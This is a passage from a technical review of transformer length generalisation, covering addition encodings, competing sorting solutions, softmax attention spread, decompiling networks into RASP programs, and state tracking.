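| Zhou, Alon and colleagues | FIRE, random positions and letters | 40 digits | over 98% at 100 digits (best of ten) |
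| McLeish and colleagues | Abacus | 20 digits | at least 95% at 120 digits (five networks) |
| Cho and colleagues | letters | 30 digits | good up to about 50 digits, 0% from 70 (median) |
| Same | coupled positions | 30 digits | over 95% at 200 digits (median) |

The rows differ in more than the encoding, so the best comparisons are those within one experiment. Cho and colleagues made an especially direct one with rotary encoding, which is common in large language models. This encoding rotates the vectors compared in attention by an angle proportional to each token's position, so that the score depends on the distance between tokens. A 12-layer network with ordinary rotary encoding, trained on sums of up to 40 digits, failed as soon as the sums got longer. When they instead calculated the angles from coupled positions and randomly rescaled them during training, the network did much better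 on sums of up to 100 digits. Henry and colleagues also mention evidence that ordinary rotary encoding can impair length generalization.

The failures of 2023 showed that those particular networks had not learned to add numbers of every length. But a network tested on positions it was not trained on would fail almost regardless of what it had learned about columns and carries, so the failures did not show that transformers cannot learn general addition, or that gradient descent leads only to shortcuts.

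Abacus and position coupling are both absolute position encodings, and transformers that use them have generalised to longer additions. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) is therefore too broad in describing any model that encodes absolute position as structurally unable to generalise to longer sequences. Length generalisation depends on whether training reached the position numbers that the test uses, and whether those numbers help the network find the right digits.

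### How much of the algorithm the encoding supplies

The opposite worry is that these encodings handle part of the addition for the network. Someone adding on paper first lines up the numbers, units under units and tens under tens. Abacus and position coupling do this for the network, and Cho and colleagues openly describe their method as injecting the known structure of the task. The network still has to learn the rule for a single column, which has 200 cases, and a way to work out the carry.

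The random starting point creates a more specific problem. With coupled positions, a 30-digit training sum can begin at any position number up to the limit, so over the whole of training every position number occurs with every pair of digits. A network could memorise a separate table for each of 200 positions, with 200 entries per table and 40,000 in all, and get every 200-digit sum right. The same kind of heuristic made absolute encodings fail at six digits, but it would succeed here because the test sums, though longer than those in training, contain only columns that training has covered.

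It seems unlikely that a network would learn 200 copies of the same table when one would do, but the score alone cannot rule it out. Researchers could test for this by leaving some digit pairs out of training at certain position numbers and checking whether the network still adds them correctly at those positions.

An encoding helps only with the structure it describes. McLeish and colleagues trained networks to sort up to ten numbers of up to ten digits each. On longer numbers, up to 30 digits, Abacus embeddings raised accuracy from 55% with FIRE to 69%. On longer lists, up to 30 numbers, they lowered it from 21% with FIRE to 10%. Abacus embeddings mark a digit's place within its number but not which number it belongs to.

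Adding more than two numbers raises the same difficulty. In a follow-up, *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024) gave every digit two position numbers, one for its column and one for the number it belongs to. They also had the network write out running totals, which for 57 + 48 + 96 are 0, 57, 105 and 201. Each new digit then depends on one digit of the previous total, one digit of the next number and the carry, however many numbers there are, whereas without the running totals it would depend on digits from every number.

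Cho and colleagues trained networks to add up to ten numbers of up to ten digits and tested them on up to 30 numbers of 30 digits. Without written steps, the networks did not extrapolate with any of the encodings. With written steps but with FIRE or no position encoding, they barely managed 13 numbers of 12 digits. With both written steps and positions designed for the task, two-layer networks had a median accuracy of at least 90% at every size. The largest problems require 1,023 correct tokens, so 90% accuracy on them means about 99.99% per token if errors are independent. On parity, the combination was nearly perfect up to 100 bits, while networks with FIRE or no position encoding reached about 35 bits with the same written steps. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the method applies only to tasks whose structure is already known, and that designing the steps and positions relies heavily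 on intuition.

Encodings that contain no information about columns leave more for the network to learn. *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers* (2026) uses random fractional positions during training so that the positions in the test are familiar. When adding 50 to 60,187,731,105, a network trained this way gets one digit wrong, while the standard network gets three wrong. The grid networks of Papazov and colleagues can add numbers of up to 5,000 digits, but they are not transformers.

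### A failure in four stages

A low score on longer sums can have several causes at once. Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, separated them in very small transformers trained on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The sums were written in normal digit order with leading zeros, as in 49+07=056. They contain all 200 cases of the column rule, so a case missing from training can't explain a failure on three-digit numbers.

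Shintani first tested sums that were new only in their layout. A network with absolute positions got 92% of the two-digit sums right, but less than 0.1% of the same sums written with an extra zero, as in 049+007=0056. Adding this layout to the training data raised the score to 44%. Simplified versions of Abacus and position coupling scored close to 0%, but Shintani does not present them as fair reproductions of the originals. Cho and colleagues also trained on sums of many lengths, while these networks were trained on only one, which is another likely reason for the difference in results.

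The next obstacle was the hundreds digit. The largest sum in the training data is 99 + 99 = 198, so the hundreds digit of the answer was always 0 or 1, and it was 1 exactly when the tens produced a carry. The networks had learned to use this position to signal a carry, and on real three-digit sums they tended to output that signal instead of the correct digit. Adding training examples aimed at this mistake reversed the tendency, while adding the same amount of ordinary data did not. The share of answers with the first two digits right rose from almost nothing to between 31% and 69%, depending on the carries.

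Few of those answers were completely right. Even when the first two digits were correct, the last two were both correct only 5% to 8% of the time. The networks improved most when Shintani trained them on the lower digits together with the correct upper ones. This brought the accuracy of a larger version of the network to between 72% and 75%. At least 95% of the remaining errors with correct upper digits were in the tens digit alone. That digit tended to be too low when the tens produced no carry and too high when they did. Training on a last set of targeted examples raised accuracy on the hardest sums from 66% to 82%.

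The repairs added new kinds of examples, so the final 82% does not measure extrapolation from two-digit sums. But the experiment shows how little could be learned from the original score of about 0%. The layout problem concerns the input format, not arithmetic. The carry signal is a real error about place value, but it fits every training example, so more two-digit data could not have corrected it.

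### Length learned from another task

Training on one task can also change how far a network extrapolates on another. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025; not the Cai group that studied recursion) trained transformers on reversed addition with up to 16 digits. Networks trained only on this task did not generalize to longer sums. They then trained networks on both the same addition task and subtraction with up to 32 digits. Some of these networks could add numbers of up to about 32 digits, although they had never seen a sum that long. Accuracy stayed low beyond 32 digits.

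Addition did not improve when the second task was to copy the first of two 32-digit numbers, so training on longer inputs was not enough by itself. Networks that extrapolated well also tended to use the same attention heads for both tasks, which suggests that they had learned a shared procedure. Results varied between seeds and even during a single training run. Rotary encoding worked better here than no encoding, the reverse of what many researchers had found for networks trained on one task.

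In another experiment, the longer tasks were two parts of addition, adding each column without carrying and marking the columns that produce a carry. For 57 + 68, the answers are 15 and a carry from both columns. Adding those carries one place to the left, column by column, gives 125. A network trained on both tasks at 32 digits has practised nearly all of 32-digit addition. Whether a 32-digit sum is then outside its training range depends on whether that range is defined by whole tasks or by the operations within them.

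This question is even harder to answer for language models, which train on a huge variety of text. Cai and colleagues took versions of a small language model, SmolLM, from different points in its training and trained each further on short sums. Before this further training, the model could hardly do the task. The more general text a version had been trained on, the better it extrapolated to longer sums.

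A network can also succeed on long numbers without having learned a general algorithm. Jelassi and colleagues found that relative encodings did not help with multiplying a long number by a three-digit one. They then added 50 examples with 35-digit numbers to about 5,000 training examples with up to five digits, and the network learned to multiply 35-digit numbers almost perfectly. However, it did not learn to multiply numbers of lengths in between, such as 20 digits. When the added examples had only even lengths, the network succeeded only on even lengths.

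### Tests of long carries

The scores at 100 digits or more, from McLeish and colleagues, Cho and colleagues, and Zhou, Alon and colleagues, all measure accuracy on random sums, not on sums chosen for their long carries. Zhou, Alon and colleagues found errors about equally common with and without a carry, but that comparison doesn't measure how far the carries went. Shintani chose sums for their carries, but those sums had only three digits.

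Jelassi and colleagues sorted 20-digit sums by their longest run of consecutive carries. Nearly all errors occurred in sums with at least two carries in a row, and longer runs made no further difference. Each column in a run may produce a carry on its own, as in 999 + 999, so a run is not necessarily a carry chain, in which one carry causes the next. About half of all columns in random sums produce a carry, so runs are common even though long carry chains are rare.

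The reversed order makes long carries easier for a transformer than they were for the Neural GPU. If the network works out each carry from the previous column's two input digits and its written answer digit, it can pass a carry through any number of columns, one step at a time. A network that used only the two input digits would get about 1% of random 100-digit sums right, so the high scores rule this out. They don't rule out a network that works out the carry from the previous four columns of the input, because it would score above 99%.

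Cho and colleagues found some evidence for the better method. In a one-layer network trained on sums of up to five digits, one attention head attended to exactly the three digits it needed. However, this doesn't show what the network does with those digits. Testing the networks that passed at 200 digits on sums such as 999…9 + 1 would show whether they use the same method.

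## Sorting: two solutions with the same training accuracy

In the addition experiments of Zhou, Alon and colleagues, how far a network extrapolated depended largely on the random seed, but the experiments did not show what the successful networks did differently. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) investigated this question for sorting in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*. All their networks sorted lists of the training length perfectly, but each used one of two algorithms, only one of which worked on longer lists.

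### One search or two

The input is a list of 16 different integers between 1 and 256 in random order. The network has to write them from smallest to largest. At each step, it must find the successor of the number it has just written, meaning the next larger number in the list. The transformers had two layers, although one is enough for the task, with one attention head per layer and no positional encoding. They trained on about 246 million random lists.

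Gatmiry and colleagues then removed the attention from the second layer and tested the networks again on lists of 16. Some still sorted every list, and the researchers call these single-stage. The others, which they call two-stage, sorted almost none. On longer lists, the two-stage networks were almost perfect up to 256 numbers, the longest list possible, while the single-stage networks got worse as the lists grew.

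In a single-stage network, one attention head does all the searching. Suppose the network has just written 40, and the list still contains 52, 61 and 130. The head gives most of its weight to 52 but some to 61, so its output is a blend of candidates. The later parts of the network seem to pick out the right one, since the network usually writes the correct number even when the head gives the most weight to a wrong one. The average count of numbers that each receive more than 4% of the weight rises from 3.6 at the training length to 8.7 at eight times that length, so the later parts probably receive blends unlike any in training.

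A rough calculation shows why it is hard for one head to be more selective. In the first layer, a candidate's score depends only on the candidate and the number just written. Attention weights are proportional to e^score, so the successor gets nine times the weight of its nearest rival only if its score is higher by log 9, or about 2.2. Any number could be the successor, so after the model writes 1, each of the 255 candidates would have to outscore the next one up by 2.2, and the scores would have to span about 560.

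Two-stage networks divide the work by the size of the gap between a number and its successor, with the first layer mostly handling small gaps. Without the second layer's attention, most still found the successor when the gap was 1 but failed at larger gaps. Gatmiry and colleagues also forced each layer to attend to a number they chose. At large gaps, the network almost always wrote the number chosen for the second layer, and the first layer's direct route to the output had hardly any influence. At a gap of 1, both routes could affect the answer, but how much each did varied with the seed.

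The first layer also appears to set an upper limit for the second. If the first layer attends to 61 after the network has written 40, the second attends mainly to numbers between 40 and 61 and picks out 52. To test this, the researchers forced the first layer to attend to higher and higher numbers. The second layer's focus also moved up, usually staying below the forced number, and then levelled off. This limit would mean that the second layer only has to rank the numbers in a short range. At ordinary gaps, the second layer gave the most weight to the correct number about 99.5% of the time, compared with 86% for the first. This account is still partly a hypothesis. The researchers did not write out either solution as a complete program, though others have done so for a sorting transformer by decompiling it.

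### Close numbers are rare in short lists and common in long ones

If a list contains K of the 256 values, including v, the chance that v + 1 is also in the list is (K − 1)/255. The table also gives the average gap between neighbours in the sorted list, (256 + 1)/(K + 1), and the average number of places where three consecutive integers all occur.

| Length of list | Chance that v + 1 is in the list | Average gap | Runs of three per list |
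|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6% | 15.1 | 0.05 |
| 32 | 12% | 7.8 | 0.5 |
| 64 | 25% | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| 128 | 50% | 2.0 | 31 |
| 256 | 100% | 1.0 | 254 |

Single-stage networks cannot sort lists of consecutive integers, such as 101 to 116 in random order, even at the training length of 16. The chance of drawing such a list at random is about 1 in 4 × 10^22, so training almost certainly never included one, and a random test of that length would almost certainly not include one either. A tester who suspected the problem could expose it with one such list. Random tests expose it only when the lists are longer, because longer lists contain more numbers that are close together.

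Long random sums did not reveal the Neural GPU's weakness because long carry chains are rare even in very long numbers. In sorting, the range of values is fixed, so longer lists are also denser. To separate the effects of length and density, one could train networks on short lists drawn from 2,048 values and test them on lists of 128 numbers from the same range. The average gap between sorted numbers in the test lists would be about 16, close to that in the original training lists. If single-stage networks sorted these lists, density rather than length would explain their failure on the original long lists.

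A perfect score on the longest list is weak evidence that a network has learned to sort. A list of 256 contains every value, so a network could get every number after the first right by always adding one to the current number. Gatmiry and colleagues tested every length from 2 to 256, and this rule would have failed on the shorter lists.

They also varied the training length, with 50 seeds at each length. Two-stage networks trained on lists shorter than 16 differed in how well they extrapolated, and none did so perfectly. Single-stage networks trained on lists of 64, in which close numbers are common, could sort consecutive integers. But long training lists contain few large gaps. According to Gatmiry and colleagues, every network failed abruptly once a gap exceeded a certain size, and this size shrank as the training lists grew longer. Two-stage networks usually handled larger gaps than single-stage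 ones, but by the definition used here, even they had learned a heuristic, though one with very wide coverage. Longer random lists are a poor test for this weakness because their gaps are smaller.

The contrast between the two solutions depends on having only one head per layer. When networks of the same width had two heads per layer, all of them were single-stage and sorted longer lists. One-layer networks with two heads also sorted longer lists. The benefit may therefore come from a second search, whether or not it takes place in a second layer.

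### Changing the outcome through the starting weights

All seeds saw the training data in the same order, so the starting weights alone determined which solution a network learned. Gatmiry and colleagues found that they could control which one it learned. They drew each layer's starting weights at random with a typical size, or scale, of 0.01, and trained 100 seeds per setting on lists of 16 numbers from 128 possible values.

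| Scale of first layer | Scale of second layer | Two-stage networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0% |
| 0.010 | 0.010 | 26% |
| 0.010 | 0.013 | 100% |

They suggest that a layer with larger starting weights develops a useful structure sooner. If the first layer solves the task early, little error remains to train the second. The control was imperfect, because some networks with a strongly enlarged second layer relied on it too much and extrapolated less well.

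Which solution a network learned also depended on its width and on the number of possible values. With 64 values, nearly all networks were single-stage, and with 512, most were two-stage. With 256, all networks that kept 32 numbers per token were two-stage, but none that kept 80 were, so the wider networks were less likely to learn the solution that extrapolates.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) found similar splits in counting and addition. They trained 200 networks of each size on reversed addition with index hints, with numbers of up to 35 digits, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the scores formed two clusters, one high and one low, much like the carry limits of the 1,121 Neural GPUs. Exact-match accuracy can exaggerate such a split, so Zhao and colleagues also measured the network's error on the worst digit of each answer, which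 changes gradually, and the clusters remained.

As the networks grew, the share that scored above 20% rose fairly steadily, but the most common score jumped from low to high. Someone who trained only one network of each size might therefore see a sharp threshold, even though the chance of success had risen gradually. Averages can also mislead, since a mean score of 50% may come from a group in which half the networks succeed and half fail.

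### Finding the minimum, and whether simpler solutions extrapolate better

In sorting, the two-stage networks extrapolated better, even though the single-stage networks use less of the available machinery. Several of the theories described earlier would suggest the opposite, because they assume that training favours simple programs and that these are the ones that extrapolate. Gatmiry and colleagues tested whether the pattern holds elsewhere by training the same kind of network to find the smallest of 16 numbers between 1 and 4,096, with repeats allowed. The seeds again produced single-stage and two-stage solutions, but this time the single-stage networks extrapolated better.

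The two-stage networks made errors when many numbers were close to the minimum. A random list of 16 has, on average, about 0.4 other numbers within 100 of the minimum, while a list of 256 has about six. Single-stage networks did better on such lists but worse on some lists with repeated numbers. In both tasks, the solution that extrapolated was the one whose error-prone inputs did not become much more common as length increased.

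A third task gave a less clear result. Each network received a set of coin values and an amount, and had to repeatedly subtract the largest coin that fit. With coins of 1, 5 and 12 and an amount of 29, the remainders are 17, 5 and 0. Networks that relied more on the second layer tended to extrapolate better, but the networks did not separate clearly into two groups.

The number of layers a network needs is only one measure of simplicity. A single-stage sorter uses one attention layer, but the rest of the network has to separate the values that layer blends together, which may take a complicated function. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (Urdshals and Urdshals, 2025) used another measure, the local learning coefficient, which is lower when the weights can vary more without raising the error. The study trained a one-layer transformer with two heads to sort ten numbers. Partway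 through training, the heads stopped covering overlapping ranges of numbers and divided the range between them. The coefficient and the error on ordinary lists both fell, but the error on lists with closer numbers did not. The solution became simpler by this measure without extrapolating better.

Which rule counts as simple may also depend on the network. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 transformers to classify strings of brackets. Every training string was either properly balanced or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a network could succeed by checking the nesting or by comparing the two totals. The test strings, such as ))((, had equal totals but wrong nesting. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy within the training range, but different networks followed different rules on the test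 strings. One-layer networks never learned the nesting rule. Weight decay shrinks the weights during training and is often thought to favour simple solutions. It made two-layer networks more likely to check the nesting but three-layer networks more likely to compare totals.

A few one-layer networks classified the test strings by their first bracket alone. They cannot have relied on this rule in the training range, because it misclassifies half of the incorrect strings there. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early training and that the network suppressed it only on inputs like those it was trained on. If so, a failed extrapolation test can reveal a heuristic that the network does not use on its training inputs.

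### Why attention spreads out in longer lists

Longer lists also affect attention directly. Transformers convert scores into weights with a function called softmax, which gives item k out of n the weight

e^(s_k) / (e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_n))

where s_k is the item's score. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that the weights must spread out if all scores stay between fixed limits m and M. The top of the fraction is then at most e^M and the bottom at least n × e^m, so no item can have a weight above e^(M−m)/n. This limit approaches zero as n grows. They also proved that the scores do stay between such limits in a standard transformer whose tokens come from a finite set.

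In Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, the highest and lowest scores in an attention head differed by 5.7 on average when the model processed a file of about 4,000 tokens. An item that outscores all others by this much gets 95% of the weight among 16 items, 54% among 256 and 7% among 4,096. To get more than half the weight among n items, it must outscore the others by more than log(n − 1), which is close to log n for long lists. Gatmiry and colleagues give almost the same condition for minimum-finding. If the second-smallest number occurs n times, the minimum outweighs all the copies together only if its score is higher by more than log n.

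Veličković and colleagues trained a network with one attention head to report a property of the largest of up to 16 items. It was right 98.6% of the time with 16 items, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384. Tasks that average over all items avoid this problem because they do not require concentrating the weight on one item. The theorem also does not rule out sorting up to 256 different values, since a lead of about 5.5 over every other number is enough at the maximum length.

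### Keeping attention focused

One remedy is to multiply the scores by log n, as Chiang and Cholak (2022) proposed in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*. An item that leads all others by δ then gets the weight

n^δ / (n^δ + n − 1)

which approaches one as n grows, provided δ is greater than 1. In translation, this helped networks trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens with longer ones, and made no significant difference when training and test sentences had similar lengths. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, added an adjustable factor to the scaling. Veličković and colleagues instead adjusted how sharply softmax favours high scores according to how spread out the weights already were. Without retraining, this raised accuracy from 53.8% to 57.7% with 1,024 items and from 12.4% to 14.0% with 16,384. They describe the method as ad hoc and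 still subject to their theorem.

Another approach gives some items a weight of exactly zero, so that they take no weight from the rest. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues combined this with learned scaling in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025). They trained small transformers on sequences of 64 tokens and measured exact-match accuracy on longer ones. In the recall task, the network had to look up the values for given keys.

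| Task | Times training length | Softmax | Scaled softmax | Sparse and scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1,024 | 3.0% | 26.7% | 95.3% |
| Copying | 64 | 85.5% | 95.8% | 86.6% |
| Reversing | 4 | 0% | 0% | 96.4% |
| Sorting | 2 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Sorting | 4 | 0% | 0% | 79.7% |
| Sorting | 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Networks with sparse attention sorted much longer lists, but they still failed completely at eight times the training length. Softmax cannot be the whole reason for the failures at twice the training length, because Gatmiry and colleagues' two-stage networks also use it and sort lists 16 times as long as those in training.

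Researchers can also reduce the number of items that compete. Yan, Swersky and colleagues (*Neural Execution Engines*, 2020) trained transformers on the steps of selection sort, which repeatedly finds the smallest remaining number. After training on lists of up to eight numbers, a standard transformer correctly sorted fewer than 10% of lists of 100. It often confused close numbers such as 53 and 54, and its attention blurred on longer lists. The researchers then changed how the network represents numbers and added a mask that hides numbers it has already written. The new network made no errors on lists of 100, even though 40% of the test data consisted of numbers that were close together. However, as with the traces for the Neural Programmer-Interpreter, the researchers had supplied the algorithm, and the network only had to learn its steps.

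Focusing attention helps only if the model attends to the right item. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, trained language models on texts of 8,192 tokens and had them find facts in longer ones. In a model with ordinary attention, scaling the attention scores at test time roughly halved the growth in attention's spread and largely restored accuracy on the two simpler tasks at about 32,000 tokens. Since the model had not been retrained, it could already recognise the right passages, but the spread of its attention had hidden this.

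Hu and colleagues also compared two designs that attend only to a fixed number of text blocks. In both, attention stayed about equally focused as texts grew longer. One kept at least 80% of its original accuracy up to about 512,000 tokens, while the other lost most of its accuracy by 32,000. At about 64,000 tokens, the better design ranked a block with the required evidence first in at least one layer for 71% to 98% of the facts, depending on the task, compared with at most 10% for the other design.

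## Programs extracted from networks that pass and fail

Gatmiry and colleagues could describe their two sorting solutions only in outline. If a network that extrapolates contains a general algorithm, researchers should be able to read that algorithm out of the weights. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues tried this with small transformers on 28 tasks in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026). Three of these researchers had helped develop the C-RASP theory, which predicts which tasks transformers can learn for all lengths. Its predictions had been good, but a network could match them without containing anything like a C-RASP program.

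### Turning weights into a program

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, and every layer adds its results to that list. The final list is therefore a sum of contributions, one for each route that information can take through the layers. Huang and colleagues give each route its own variable and write the network as a program with four operations:

- Select scores pairs of positions, as attention does.
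- Aggregate uses those scores to mix information from several positions.
- An element-wise operation applies a function at each position separately.
- Project turns a variable into scores for the possible next symbols.

The program gives exactly the same answers as the network, provided that the network's layer normalisation can be simplified. Layer normalisation divides each token's numbers by their spread, which differs from token to token. The program has to divide by a constant instead, so the translation works only if this change barely affects the network's answers.

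At first, the programs can be very long. A one-layer network with four attention heads becomes 56 lines, and a four-layer network becomes 16,201,616. Each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, because information can pass through any of the four heads or bypass them, and then pass through or bypass the feedforward part. Attention also compares variables in pairs, so in deeper networks each added layer multiplies the number of lines by almost a hundred.

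Huang and colleagues shorten a program by replacing the information that a connection carries with a constant. If the answers stay the same, they delete the connection. A training procedure does this for all connections together, with a penalty for each one it keeps. It starts with large groups of connections, so nobody has to write out all 16 million lines.

The researchers then tried to replace the remaining tables of numbers with simple operations from a library, such as "the same symbol" or "one position back". This worked for about a third of the select and project operations and a fifth of the element-wise ones. They interpreted the others by looking at which inputs led to which outputs. They called a decompilation successful if the shortened program gave the same answer as the network on at least 90% of random inputs.

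### What the programs do

One task was to name the most frequent letter in a string. The 56-line program and the 16-million-line program both shrank to the same three lines:

1. Average over all symbols so far, which gives each symbol's share of the input.
2. Use each letter's share as its score.
3. Answer with the letter that has the highest score.

For "banana", with a marker before and after it, the shares are 3/8 for a, 2/8 for n and 1/8 for b, so the answer is a. No step depends on the length of the string, but as with the nested brackets, a real network will make mistakes on very long strings if two letters are almost equally common.

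Another program copies a list in which no number occurs twice. Suppose the list is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the network has already written 14 and 23:

1. Each position records the number just before it, so the position of the 6 records 23.
2. The network looks for the position whose record matches the number it has just written, 23.
3. It writes the number at that position, which is 6.

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues had proposed this method to explain why transformers can learn to copy such lists at any length. The extracted program shows that at least one trained network uses it.

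Networks with nearly the same score can also contain different programs. In a harder copying task, single symbols could repeat but pairs of neighbouring symbols could not. After 3,300 training steps, one network compared the latest symbol and the one before it separately, then added the two scores. With more training, it combined three neighbouring symbols into one representation and compared those representations. Both versions copied more than 99% of strings of 101 to 150 symbols correctly, so the extrapolation test could not have revealed the change.

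### Which networks yielded a program

Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of 51 to 150. They counted a network as generalising if it was correct on at least 90% of the inputs longer than 100 symbols. For each task, they tried many network sizes and training settings and kept the network that extrapolated best.

The best network generalised on eight of the 11 algorithmic tasks, and the researchers could decompile all eight. On the other three (parity, binary addition and copying strings of two symbols), no network generalised, and they could not decompile the best one. For 14 of the 17 formal languages, a network generalised. They extracted a program for nine of those 14 languages and for none of the other three.

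Some of the failures are weak evidence about the link between extrapolation and programs. The best networks for parity, addition and one of the languages had not mastered the training range, where they scored 94%, 50% and 68%. A network without a working method can't be expected to yield a short program. Another of the failing languages scored 88% on long inputs, just below the limit.

Comparisons within a task are more informative. Two networks of the same size were trained to count from one number to another, with different learning rates (how much training changes the weights at each step). Both made no errors in the training range. On the longest inputs, one scored 95% and the other 0%, and only the first yielded a program. The difference cannot be due to the task or network size.

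Huang and colleagues also trained ten networks with different seeds on each of the eight successful tasks:

| Task | Networks that generalised | Networks decompiled |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 10 | 10 |
| Most frequent bit | 10 | 10 |
| Most frequent bit in each of three interleaved strings | 0 | 2 |
| Counting | 1 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 |
| Copying, no repeated symbols | 7 | 7 |
| Copying, no repeated pairs | 10 | 7 |
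| Copying backwards | 8 | 9 |

The two columns mostly agree, but at least three networks yielded a program without passing the extrapolation test, and at least three passed without yielding one. The link between extrapolation and short programs is therefore weaker in these experiments than the results for the best networks suggest.

### When no program comes out

The researchers could not extract a program for five of the 14 languages on which networks generalised. One of the five is the language of balanced brackets nested at most three deep. They could decompile the networks for maximum depths of two, four and twelve, all of which compare the numbers of opening and closing brackets. The network for depth three very likely uses a similar method. Its decompilation failed at the simplification of layer normalisation, so the fault probably lies with the extraction rather than the network.

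Across all the best networks, a program could be extracted from 17 of the 22 that generalised and from none of the six that did not. On these figures, a failed extraction lowers the odds that a network generalises by a factor of about four and is much weaker evidence than a successful extraction.

Huang and colleagues reply that networks that don't generalise shouldn't be expected to decompile, since they probably rely on heuristics with no short program. They treat these failures as a finding about the networks, not a defect of the method. They accept that the method can miss a program that is there but consider this uncommon, although it happened for five of 14 languages. A failure also looks the same whether the network has no program or the method has missed it.

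Failing networks are also harder to decompile because the program had to agree with the network on inputs of up to 150 symbols, including those the network got wrong, and erratic mistakes are hard to reproduce in a few lines of code. Huang and colleagues checked this with six networks that were almost perfect in the training range and failed beyond it. When the program only had to match inputs of up to 50 symbols, they could decompile three of the six. A network that fails an extrapolation test can therefore contain a compact program for the lengths it was trained on.

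In one case, the failure to extract a program may have been better evidence of what the network had learned than its test score. The language consists of strings of 0s, 1s and 2s whose last symbol other than 2 is a 0. No C-RASP program recognises this language, yet a network scored 100% on strings of up to 150 symbols. Huang and colleagues suggest that their test strings were too easy. Only about one in 600 uniformly random strings of 150 symbols contains ten 2s in a row, so a heuristic that looks back ten symbols would almost always be right.

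### How closely the programs match

A program that agrees with its network on 90% of random inputs can still be much less accurate. The sorting network sorted practically every long test list correctly, but the program extracted from it gets about one list in ten wrong. One program for the three interleaved strings met the 90% limit after pruning, but its agreement fell to 80% once simple operations had replaced its tables. Rare inputs are a particular problem because pruning can delete a part of the network that matters only for them. A program extracted this way from one of the Neural GPUs might contain a complete rule for carrying or lack one for long carries, and its agreement score would be nearly the same in either case.

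An extracted program can reveal weaknesses that a test score doesn't. The network for brackets nested two deep made no errors on strings of up to 150 symbols, but its program gives opening and closing brackets unequal weights. Huang and colleagues note that such an imbalance may eventually cause errors on much longer strings. A tester who sees the imbalance can check for those errors by testing longer strings.

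The sorting program also fits the explanation for the earlier sorting results. It finds each number with a single search, like the single-stage networks that did badly on longer lists. But its training lists had up to 50 numbers from a range of about 150, so they often contained numbers that were close together.

Each of these networks had at most four layers and learned a single task. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a short program, because its training data are so varied. They think language models may still contain short programs for particular tasks. Researchers have found attention heads in language models that work like the copying program.

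### Two mechanisms for following a shuffle

Larger networks are harder to translate completely into programs, but researchers can still test whether their internal values fit a proposed algorithm. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to follow a series of 100 shuffles of three or five objects and give the order after each one. Most experiments used Pythia, a small language model already trained on ordinary text.

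The models learned one of two mechanisms. One is the associative mechanism, the shortcut that Liu and colleagues had described for automata. Each layer combines neighbouring stretches of the sequence into longer ones, so seven layers are enough for 100 shuffles.

The other mechanism first computes parity. Any shuffle amounts to an even or odd number of swaps, and the model can find the parity of the whole sequence by counting the odd shuffles. With three objects, this reduces the six possible orders to three. The model then finds the right one by combining stretches of the sequence, as in the associative mechanism.

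To tell the mechanisms apart, Li and colleagues changed the first shuffle of a sequence, then restored some of the model's original internal values, layer by layer, to see when the original answer came back. They also trained simple classifiers to read the parity and the order from each layer. In parity-based models, the classifiers could read the parity in early layers, well before the order. Some attention heads in these models focused almost entirely on odd shuffles, which no head did in the associative models. Li and colleagues caution that a model using either algorithm would have to show that algorithm's signs, but that showing them does not prove the model uses it.

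Both mechanisms worked up to about the training length, then accuracy fell steeply. The associative models generally extrapolated better. The parity-based models still got the parity right at lengths where they got the order wrong, while the associative models began to fail on both at the same length. Scoring parity separately can therefore help identify the mechanism from the answers alone, which a single exact-match score cannot do.

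The difference also appeared when Li and colleagues trained five models on gradually longer sequences. All five mastered sequences of 25 shuffles. The two that became associative could also handle sequences of 50 without further training, but the three that became parity-based could not.

Neither mechanism is a general algorithm, because a fixed number of layers can combine only a limited number of shuffles. This limit does not explain why the associative models failed soon after 100 shuffles, since twelve layers that each double the number of shuffles combined could cover 4,096. A more likely cause is that the training sequences contained no positions beyond 100.

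The order of the training data alone could determine which mechanism a model learned. Pythia models pretrained on ordinary text tended to learn the associative mechanism, while those that started from random weights tended to learn the parity-based one. Models that Li and colleagues first trained to predict only the parity consistently learned the parity-based mechanism.

### Connected graphs and the choice of training data

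In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, the training graphs determined whether a network learned an algorithm or a heuristic. The network receives a table showing which nodes of a graph share an edge, and must output whether a path connects each pair of nodes.

Repeatedly multiplying the table by itself shows which nodes are connected. If the table A has a 1 for each edge and for each node paired with itself, the entry for nodes i and j in A^k is the number of k-step routes between them, where a step may also stay in place. Two nodes are connected if this number is above zero for some k. An attention layer can multiply three copies of its input, so one layer covers routes of up to three steps, two layers cover up to nine, and L layers cover up to 3^L.

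The researchers proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can be right on every graph whose diameter, the greatest distance between two connected nodes, is at most 3^L. They also proved that, if no weight is negative and the graph has enough nodes, such a network must fail on some graph of diameter 3^L + 1. Trained networks matched the theory. Two-layer networks were at least 99% accurate for connected nodes up to nine steps apart and unreliable beyond that, and three-layer networks reached their limit at 27 steps.

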